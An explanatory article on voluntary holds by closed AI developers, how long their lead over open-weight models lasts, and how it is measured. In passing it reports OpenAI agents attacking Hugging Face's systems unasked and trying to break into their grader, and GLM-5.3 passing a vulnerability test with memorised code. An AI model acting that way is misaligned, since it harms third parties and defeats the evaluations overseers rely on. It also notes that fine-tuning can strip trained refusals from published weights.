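# Agreements among closed AI developers that cover only their lead over open-weight models

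## What is an agreement that covers only the lead over open-weight models?

An agreement that covers only the lead over open-weight models is a promise among companies that run their AI models on their own servers. They agree to keep a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks, from the public. The agreement is effective only until another developer publishes a model with the same capability for anyone to download. After that, it protects nobody, because anyone who wants the capability can get it from the published model. No such agreement between AI companies was publicly known as of December 2026. The idea is mostly a way to analyse what voluntary restraint can achieve while some developers give their models away.

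### Weights, and what follows their release

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called its weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Further training makes it useful at particular tasks and teaches it to refuse certain requests. The largest training runs are extremely expensive, but they produce a set of files, and anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run the model.

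A *closed model* is one whose weights stay with its developer. Users send requests over the internet and the developer's machines return answers, which leaves the developer a good deal of control. It can monitor requests, run a second program that blocks dangerous ones, suspend an account, or switch the model off. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. (The press often calls such models "open source", though strictly that term also requires the developer to share training code and information about the data.)

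Publishing weights is irreversible because copies spread to other sites and private machines within hours. The blocking program runs on the developer's server, so it is not included in the files, and a user can weaken or remove the model's trained refusals with a short round of extra training. Users also don't need an account that the developer could suspend. A developer that learns a month later that its model gives real help with biological weapons can do little more than take down its own download page.

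In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to open-weight models, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. Anthropic sells access to its closed Claude models, so he has an interest here. *Šef Anthropica ne strahuje od otvorenih modela AI*, an article from the Croatian outlet tportal, reports that he cited Britain's AI Security Institute in support. He was responding to defenders of open weights, who argue that broad access helps people build safeguards and helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and worries most about biology, where an attacker might weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years. He also allows that new training methods may make open-weight models safer, so the claim that they cannot be recalled is firmer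 than the claim that they cannot be made safe.

### Why the best downloadable model sets the limit

In a hypothetical case, a closed developer finishes a model in March that can find and exploit flaws in common software, and keeps it from general use. In September, another company publishes the weights of a model that does this equally well. The *lead* on this capability is the six months between the date the closed developer could first have deployed it and the date an open-weight model offered it. If the developer waits until June to release its model, it has postponed general access by three months. If it waits until the following March, its *hold* lasts twelve months, but the *effective delay*, the part of the hold that keeps the capability out of general reach, is only six months.

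A rival closed developer could also end the delay by selling access to its own model, but that rival can join the agreement, and it can still control its model after selling access. A single publisher of weights outside the agreement is enough to end the delay, because attackers will use whichever downloadable model is best for their purpose. This became a concrete prospect in July 2026, when Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched a model called Kimi K3 and made it open-weight on 27 July. ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), a repost of a Gizmodo article, describes K3 as ranking above most of what companies like Anthropic and OpenAI then offered. The best closed models may still have been ahead, and a general ranking shows little about any one dangerous skill.

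Developers of open-weight models are not part of such an agreement, partly for a technical reason. A closed developer can promise to monitor how people use its model, or to give access only to security teams. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer keep either promise. It can only promise not to publish them, which for a company built on open releases means giving up its product.

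Many of them are also Chinese, answer to other authorities and, as Amodei notes, train their models beyond the reach of American law. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush models out, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable ones in-house for months. Companies outside China also have an interest in open weights. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, the model-hosting site Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral signed a July 2026 letter urging policymakers not to impose broad, premature restrictions on open models, as tportal reported.

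Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and he accepts that they would work only if they were global, with China taking part. If governments set up such tests, the rules would also cover publishers of open weights, and an agreement among closed developers alone would matter much less.

### Withholding, restricting and slowing

Public debate in the autumn of 2026 ran together several things that a developer can do in the name of restraint.

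A developer can finish a model and withhold it from general use. This is the kind of hold in the invented case above, and it is the subject here. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, raised a similar idea when he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from public deployment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. During a hold, the developer can still use the model itself, even to build the next one, so a hold gives no protection against what a model does before release. For example, a longer wait before public release would not have prevented a swarm of OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face's systems without being asked to in the summer of 2026, or from trying to break into the software that was grading them.

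A developer can also restrict access to vetted users. A model that finds software flaws, for example, might go only to the teams that maintain browsers and operating systems. For the general public this is the same as a hold, but it lets some people outside the laboratory use the model during the wait. Every extra user, however, increases the risk that the capability will leak or that a competitor will collect outputs to train on.

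Slowing the training of new models is a different act. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, for its next flagship. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, with smaller-scale research continuing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, also concerns this kind of restraint. The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. Their reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

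ChinaTalk makes the same distinction between slowing development and delaying release. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, slow the growth of capabilities. Longer waits before release do not, so the article does not count them as pacing. A laboratory that slows its training loses some of its lead unless its followers slow down too. If it instead withholds a finished model, it uses up time it already has, and its next model can still arrive on schedule.

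### Amodei's limiting principle

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies improve their models more slowly. By pacing, he means that training continues, but companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm this. In the first of his plan's three steps, each company gives independent evaluators the access that an employee would have. In the second, companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes as a ladder of four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

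Amodei writes that democracies coordinating their pacing can slow down by no more than the lead, measured in time, that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the research organisation GovAI, quotes this passage and a related one, which says that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible to have "breathing room" for pacing.

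Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer, though policy implied that a larger lead is always better. This is a serious problem for the principle as a guide to action, because it limits restraint without specifying how large a lead must be before restraint can begin. An official who opposes any slowdown can therefore cite it at any size of lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) objects instead to measuring the lead in months of research. Parrack argues that America's real edge over China is having about nine times the computing power for AI, which suggests that the US could pace development without giving up its advantage.

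According to the column in The New Indian Express, Amodei's plan contains a tension because he wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The column cites a mathematical model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the player behind stops sprinting once it fears a catastrophe more, but not when its supply of chips is cut. Early reactions from China were not encouraging. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called Amodei's language about a Chinese lead "hostile" and "groundless".

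When the principle is applied to withholding models instead of slowing training, the lead limits how long the measure is useful, but exceeding that limit is not dangerous. A country that slows its training by more than its lead falls behind, and Amodei fears that an authoritarian state could turn the resulting advantage into permanent military superiority. A company that withholds a finished model for longer than its lead over open-weight models loses sales and postpones nothing with the extra months, but it still has the model, and waiting alone does not give anyone a decisive advantage.

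### The lead over China and the lead over open weights

Amodei's principle concerns authoritarian regimes, whereas an agreement of the kind discussed here ends when anyone publishes the weights of a good enough model. The two leads overlap a great deal, because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, but either lead can shrink without the other. In September 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-Max only through its own services. A closed model like that can narrow the lead over China without changing the lead over open-weight models. The American company OpenAI had published the weights of its two gpt-oss models a month earlier, and Meta, also American, had done the same for years with its Llama series. A good enough American open-weight model can end a hold even if no Chinese company has caught up at all.

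Amodei's July statement on Anthropic's website separates two concerns. His primary concern is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful models than the United States has. He considers open weights irrelevant to that threat, and suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that developers train in secret and give only to the Chinese army and security ministry. His secondary concern is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights do raise these risks, whichever country they come from. The first concern requires tracking the best Chinese model, released or not, and the second requires tracking the best downloadable model from any country.

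The two threats call for different remedies. Amodei presents chip export controls as the most direct answer to the first threat and only an indirect help with the second, and they do nothing to stop an American company from publishing weights. A treaty with Beijing would leave Mistral free to publish in France. Closed developers also could not safely use their lead over China to decide how long to withhold a model. They might keep withholding it after an American open-weight release had made that pointless, or stop withholding it because a closed Chinese model had caught up, even though the public still could not download the capability.

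### What the companies have agreed so far

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development. They did so in public statements, with no common terms. A few days later, Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the proposals depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation, and that competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition were all obstacles.

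A joint document followed on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones that the White House announced in December: external auditors, internal controls and board committees to review compliance. None of them is about withholding a model. Meta and Nvidia did not contradict themselves by signing the accord two months after they signed the letter in defence of open models.

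The closest thing to a claim that a pact exists is a lawsuit by four consumers, who allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI. They sued under the Sherman Act, the American statute against agreements that restrain trade. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint rests on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. These statements are weak evidence of a deal. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Companies that already had a firm agreement would be unlikely to publicize their need for permission.

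The documented actions are by individual companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from the same month, looks to legislation for measures beyond these individual decisions.

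There are two opposed views of what a hold can achieve, whether companies act singly or together. One is that even a few months are worthwhile, because developers can test a model properly and defenders can repair software before attackers get the same tools. ChinaTalk adds that later releases may even preserve the lead, since followers would have less to learn from. The other view starts from the principle that a hold can do good only while the lead lasts. On that principle, an agreement can cover less time as open-weight developers catch up, and none once they draw level.

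## How much is restraint worth if an open-weight model will follow?

If a hold can do good only while the lead lasts, restraint seems to be worth the length of the lead times the risk that the hold keeps away. The formula below shows when this rule of thumb is right. It is this reference's own simple model, meant to show which quantities matter, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

### The calculation

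Suppose a closed developer has a model with one dangerous capability and could release it today. Let *h* be how long the developer holds the model back and *L* its lead over open-weight models, both in months.

The effective delay, *D*, is the shorter of the two:

*D* = min(*h*, *L*).

During the effective delay *D*, the hold prevents the harm people would have done with the closed model, beyond what they could already do with existing models and tools. Let *r* be this extra harm per month. The public also goes without the model's ordinary uses, such as writing software, and *b* is their value per month. The net gain from the delay itself is *D*(*r* − *b*).

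Defenders may also use the time to repair software or improve their monitoring. The preparation benefit, *a*(*D*), is the harm avoided after the open-weight model arrives because of this work. Adding it gives the value of the hold:

*V* = *D*(*r* − *b*) + *a*(*D*).

All the terms need a common unit, such as money or lives.

The open-weight model arrives in month *L* with or without a hold, so *r* covers only what people would do through the closed developer's own service. If the developer's safeguards work well, *r* is small, and the case for a hold rests mostly on preparation. The preparation term, *a*(*D*), includes only what defenders gain from a head start, because an immediate release would have given them the model at the same time as attackers. It depends on *D* and not on *h* because the head start ends once attackers can download the capability.

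The formula reduces to *V* = *Lr*, or "lead times marginal risk", when the hold lasts at least as long as the lead (*D* = *L*), the public loses nothing by waiting (*b* = 0), and nobody uses the time to prepare (*a* = 0). This rule of thumb therefore overstates the value of holding back a model with many good uses, and understates the value of a hold that gives defenders time to finish something important.

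The formula also shows when a hold should end. Before the open-weight model arrives, holding for another month is worthwhile if the harm it prevents and the preparation it allows are together worth more than *b*, the monthly benefit. Once the defensive work is complete, holding longer is justified only if the monthly harm is greater than *b*.

### A worked example

Suppose that the hold lasts six months, and that general access would cause 10 units of extra harm and give the public 4 units of benefit each month. Each month available for preparation is worth 20 units, up to three months, after which no useful preparation remains.

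With a lead of four months, the delay is worth 4 × (10 − 4) = 24 and preparation is worth 60, so *V* = 84. With a lead of two months, the delay is worth 12 and preparation 40, so *V* = 52. Halving the lead reduces *V* by a little over a third.

Many defences, however, give no protection until they are finished. A software update protects nobody until engineers have written, tested and installed it. Suppose, then, that preparation is worth 60 if all three months are available, and nothing otherwise. A four-month lead still gives 84, but a two-month lead now gives only 12.

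| Lead in months | Value if preparation pays off month by month | Value if preparation pays off only when complete |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26 | 6 |
| 2 | 52 | 12 |
| 3 | 78 | 78 |
| 4 | 84 | 84 |
| 6 or more | 96 | 96 |

When the lead falls from four months to three, the loss is 6 units in both columns. When it falls from three to two, the loss is 26 units if the benefit of preparation builds gradually and 66 if preparation has to be complete to help. Shortening the lead does the most harm when it falls below the time that a defence needs. Cutting a lead from two years to one would do little harm to preparation if the defenders' work took three months. If the work took several years, as Amodei expects in biology, neither lead would be long enough to finish it.

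A hold can also do net harm. Suppose the model is more useful to the public, so that *b* is 12 and each month of waiting loses more than it saves. With a four-month lead and an all-or-nothing defence, the hold is still worth 52, because the completed defence outweighs the loss from waiting. With a two-month lead it is worth −4, because the public goes without the model for two months and the defenders still don't finish.

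### Holding back every new model

The calculation so far concerns one capability. A lasting agreement would probably apply to each new model in turn. This rolling hold is easy to mistake for a slowdown.

Suppose a closed developer finishes models with new dangerous capabilities in January, May and September, and holds each one until an open-weight equivalent appears three months later. The public gets the capabilities in April, August and December. Each arrives three months later than it would have without the agreement, but they still arrive every four months, so after the first delay society faces the same rate of change.

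The time between two capabilities reaching the public equals the time between the closed developer finishing them, plus any change in the effective delay. A constant delay therefore leaves the interval unchanged. A developer could lengthen the intervals by holding each model longer than the one before, but only until the hold is as long as the lead. With a three-month lead, the intervals can grow by at most three months in total.

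A shrinking lead has the opposite effect. Capabilities reach the public faster than the leading developer produces them, until the followers catch up. Suppose the lead is three months for the January model, two for the May model and one for the September model. The public then gets the capabilities in April, July and October, which is every three months, while the developer finishes a model every four.

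A rolling hold can still be valuable because it gives defenders a head start on every capability, but they need enough capacity to use it. If the same security teams need three months to deal with each capability, and a new one arrives every two months, they fall further behind with each model. Slower training would give them more time between capabilities, which holding every model for the same length of time does not do.

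### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying monthly harm by the number of months of delay makes sense for harms like online fraud, where criminals do fairly steady damage and each month without a new tool reduces it. It is much less suitable for harm that happens once and is irreversible. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that for some dangerous capabilities, most of the harm may follow once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. If a group is already waiting for such a model, a four-month delay only postpones its attack by four months, but the formula would count the attack as partly prevented.

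The value of the delay depends on what happens during the extra time. Suppose that general access brings a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe each month, and that a full defence will be ready in 24 months whatever the developers do. Immediate release leaves 24 months of exposure and a total risk of about 21%. A four-month delay leaves 20 months and a risk of about 18%. The reduction is roughly the lead multiplied by the monthly risk. But if no defence is ever ready, the total risk approaches certainty with or without the delay. The delay still provides four more months of safety, which is worth having, but it does not make the catastrophe any less likely in the long run.

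A real model also has many capabilities. Unless the developer can switch off the dangerous ones separately, it has to hold back the whole model, so *b* includes every harmless use even though *r* may come from only one or two skills. The lead can also differ between skills. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. In October 2026, its *Data Insights* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. If a particular model's leads matched those figures, a six-month hold would delay its hacking skills for the full six months, but the public could get most of its other abilities elsewhere after four months.

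Nobody knows *L* when a hold begins, and using an average lead can be misleading. In the worked example, suppose the lead is equally likely to be two months or six. The table gives 84 for the average of four months. But the average of the values for two and six months is 74 if preparation helps gradually and 54 if it helps only once complete, because extra time after the defenders finish does not make up for running out of time before they do. Uncertainty can also make a hold look better. If the defence needs three months, a lead known to be two months gives 12, while an even chance of one month or three gives 42. So a security team whose work takes three months should not give up just because the best guess for the lead is two.

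The formula also treats the lead as fixed, although a hold may itself lengthen or shorten it.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

The lead is an input to the formula. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) had already proposed an explanation of where the lead comes from, starting with the falling cost of training. Training a program to label images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

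They attribute this fall to better chips and better algorithms. The amount of computation a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Pilz and colleagues combine the two trends into what they call compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training computation. In their notation, an investment *i* buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and the available algorithms turn these into performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). As chips and algorithms improve, the same investment gives a higher *p*.

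In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe two effects of rising efficiency. Training a model to a given level costs less, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*), and each developer gets a better model for the same money (the *performance effect*). They illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual, none of whom can at first train a model with some capability X. As efficiency rises, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and finally the individual. By the time the company reaches X, the large investor already has a more dangerous capability, Y.

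So a capability can spread widely while the same developers remain in front. They call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors the *critical period*, and they want governments and developers to use it to build defences. This period is close to the lead as defined here, and in 2023 they were already treating it as a limited time to prepare.

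Their graphs are conceptual and do not give the length of this period in months. But a length follows from the simplifying assumptions in their basic model. These are that each developer spends a constant amount, that all of them benefit equally from efficiency gains, and that each can use only the models it trains itself. If the leader spends *k* times as much as a follower, and efficiency multiplies by *g* each year, the follower catches up with the leader's present level after

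log *k* / log *g* years.

The lead stays the same as long as *k* and *g* do. Technical progress alone does not shorten it, because the leader benefits from the same progress.

With published growth rates, the basic model predicts a longer lag than has been measured. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses yearly growth factors of 1.4 for hardware and 2.8 for algorithms, which makes *g* about 3.9. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 20 months to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese and open-weight developers as having roughly that disadvantage, and finds that open models trail by a fairly constant lag. The constancy fits the basic model, but the measured lag was about four months, which would require efficiency to grow a thousandfold each year. The true lead may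 well be longer, because closed developers sometimes keep their best models back, but even for a one-year lead, efficiency would have to grow tenfold each year.

The most likely explanation is that followers do not rely only on their own efforts. Epoch AI considered whether poorer developers could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. It doubted that invention or copying helped followers much more than leaders. Training on a stronger model's outputs looked more useful and might let a follower get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though Epoch AI described the evidence as patchy. A gain of that size would explain much of the discrepancy, because at Gundlach and colleagues' rates a four-month lag corresponds to a disadvantage of only about 1.6 times, which leaves followers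 a factor of about six to make up.

Open weights also let people use models they could not train themselves. In the illustration, the individual has to wait until training becomes cheap enough for one person. With open weights, the individual can download capability X as soon as the company with the moderate budget publishes its model. The length of the lead then depends almost entirely on how soon the best-equipped developer willing to publish catches up. Pilz and colleagues recognise this. The expensive hardware needed to run a large model is only a weak barrier. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less.

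The access effect is easy to see in Epoch AI's data. Moonshot trained its open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with an estimated quarter of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index of capability, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

Pilz and colleagues also relax their remaining assumption, that spending stays constant. The largest investors have increased their budgets much faster than others, which should extend their advantage. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this advantage eventually fades because each further increase in computing power improves a model less. They compare a developer whose spending on computation grows about 3.6-fold each year with one whose budget stays at $1,000. The difference in how well the two developers' models predict text grows at first, then shrinks towards zero. It peaks a little over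 three years after the two start from the same budget under their main estimates, or after about ten years under an older estimate of how much extra computation helps.

The gap, meaning the difference in capability on a given date, shrinks, but on the same figures the lead grows by about 11 months every year. The poorer developer needs nearly six years to reach the level that the richer one reached in three, and the delay keeps growing after that, even as the two models become hard to tell apart. Real open-weight developers are far richer than the one in this comparison, so the figures are not a forecast of the actual lead over them, but they show that *L* can rise while *r* falls. A long lead is worth little if the closed model can do hardly any more damage than the models people already have.

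Whether the gap closes depends on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the earlier paper, show that under these conditions models' scores must eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit, but need not on one without. Success on tasks of a fixed length cannot exceed 100%, so a cheap model's success rate can approach an expensive one's. The length of task that a model can complete has no such limit, so the expensive model may stay ahead on that measure indefinitely. Chess shows both cases, since the strongest programs can keep improving but an ordinary phone can already beat the world champion.

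When a dangerous capability has a threshold, the closed model's lead matters little once an open-weight model has crossed it, so holding the closed model back provides only a limited delay. Other aspects of misuse may have no natural limit. Fogelson and colleagues mention the number of targets that can be attacked, the speed of exploitation and the ability to adapt to active defenders. In these respects, a closed model may remain more dangerous than any downloadable one. Holding it back can then still prevent some harm after an open-weight model has learned the basic skill, because the closed model still leads in the more advanced version of that skill.

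Pilz and colleagues also thought that a coordinated pause in developing dangerous models would probably work only while few actors could build them, and that a long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of computing power. Under a hold, by contrast, development continues, so by the time others can download X, the leaders may have Y and can use it for defence, for instance to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Pilz and colleagues doubted that this would work as well in biology, where even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

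## How long is the lead, and is it shrinking?

The lead, *L*, is hard to measure because developers rarely disclose when they could first have deployed a capability. Release dates and model scores are public, so researchers measure the release lag instead. Most estimates for 2026 fall between two and seven months. They show no steady decline, and they all exclude the time a closed model spends with its developer before release.

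### Computing a lag

On 4 November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first publicly available closed model with at least that score. It was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed.

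Other researchers follow similar steps but use different scores. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, and reports an average lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index for cyber capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the results up to the summer of 2026. One set of tests has 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a beginner with some technical background to ones that require a decade of experience. The other consists of simulated networks that a model has to attack from first entry to final objective.

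Two estimates are based on how long a task a model can complete. METR, a research nonprofit, measures that length as the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fitted trends to METR's results for open and closed models, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. The research firm Lyptus applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals, according to *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* in The Decoder.

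*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, picks an early closed model from each, and measures how long open-weight models took to pass it.

| Source | Scores compared | Dates | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability index | October 2025 | 3 months on average (7 points) |
| Epoch AI | General capability index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average (8 points) |
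| AISI | Cyber tests | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | 70 cyber tasks and simulated networks | Two open-weight models of spring and summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Length of hacking tasks | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Sets of benchmarks chosen for each era | September 2024 to May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Sets of benchmarks chosen for each era | November 2025 to June 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |
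| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Trends in METR's task lengths | Data to 1 September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber capability index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November and December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| Raschka | Progress Index, Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days at release, 177 by 3 December |

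In December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months further behind the closed models than Moonshot's Chinese model was. The length of any hold therefore depended on Moonshot much more than on Amazon. If Chinese companies had stopped publishing weights, the lag on this measure would have been roughly six months.

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because researchers measure it on different days. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. If no other open-weight model overtook it in the meantime, the lag grew to 194 days by 3 November and fell to 64 the next day, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The lag on a given day is useful to a defender who wants to know what attackers can download now. For a developer deciding how long to hold a model back, the lag at release matters more, because the effective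 delay ends when the open-weight model comes out.

The lag at release can also be shorter than most of the leads that have just ended. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days is measured from Fable 5.1, the most recent closed model it caught. It also passed Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. If it was the first open-weight model to do so, Fable 5's level of performance had been available only from closed developers for 148 days.

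A small difference in score can change the lag by months, because capability advances in jumps when companies release models. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 7 April, scored 149.9. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 eight months earlier. Less than two weeks after GLM-5.1, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before Kimi K2.6. A gain of less than two points therefore cut the lag from eight months to five.

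The uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and GLM-5.1 (147.6 to 157.1) overlap, so Epoch AI's data cannot establish that Kimi K2.6 was the better model. Both lags are longer than the four-month average that Epoch AI reports for 2026, so the measured lag also depends on how a researcher chooses and averages the pairs.

The choice of test can affect the estimate even more. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. The most likely explanation is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers train models on similar ones. If so, the estimate from public tests is too low, and the lag on ordinary work could be longer than either estimate, because closed developers have more business customers and learn from how they use the models.

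Remembering training data can help a model even when the test looks realistic. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, asked Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source software. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had also seen closed models do this. Memory therefore raises the scores of both open and closed models, and its effect on the lag depends on which it helps more.

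Private tests can make the lag look longer than it is. To protect their questions, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep data, instead of sending the questions to the developer. A fault in the host's software can then lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that when the Israeli firm A Security tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in November 2026, it had to use a particular hosting route after runs through another provider proved unreliable.

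A Security's result also counts against the rule that new or private questions always favour closed models. It built web applications for the test, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, at least as many as any of the five closed models. On that evidence the lag was zero. But the closed models came only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic, and all the models worked inside A Security's own four-agent system. If the strongest closed models were missing from the test, open-weight models could match every competitor in it and still trail the frontier.

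The effort a tester puts into getting the best from a model, called elicitation, also affects the result. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The Decoder reports that Lyptus found GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour hacking tasks when given two million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and 10.5-hour tasks when given ten million. The lag seems less sensitive to effort than the scores are, since extra effort can help both open-weight and closed models. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

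The same number of tokens does not cost the same with every model, however. AISI estimated that one 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with the closed model, an attacker could make about 70 with the open-weight one. Where repeated attempts help, comparing the models at equal cost would give a shorter lag than AISI's.

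Hardware requirements, however, can lengthen the lag for some users. The Kimi K3 files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that, on Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best one for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it. People who rent access to a hosted copy don't need their own hardware, but those who don't want a hosting company to see their requests may have to run a weaker model themselves.

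### Has the lag shrunk?

AISI's results are the best evidence that the lead has shrunk, at least for cyber capability. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the same tasks.

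The change is less clear on the simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also notes that a model with the hacking skill may stall because it can't keep a long operation going. But a real intrusion is a long operation, so the longer lag may be more relevant to an agreement about serious attacks.

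By contrast, the lag on Epoch AI's general index grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Epoch's cyber estimate from October 2026 is close to the top of AISI's range from the summer. The two estimates use different tests, so this doesn't show that the cyber lag grew again, but it also doesn't support the idea that the lag kept shrinking.

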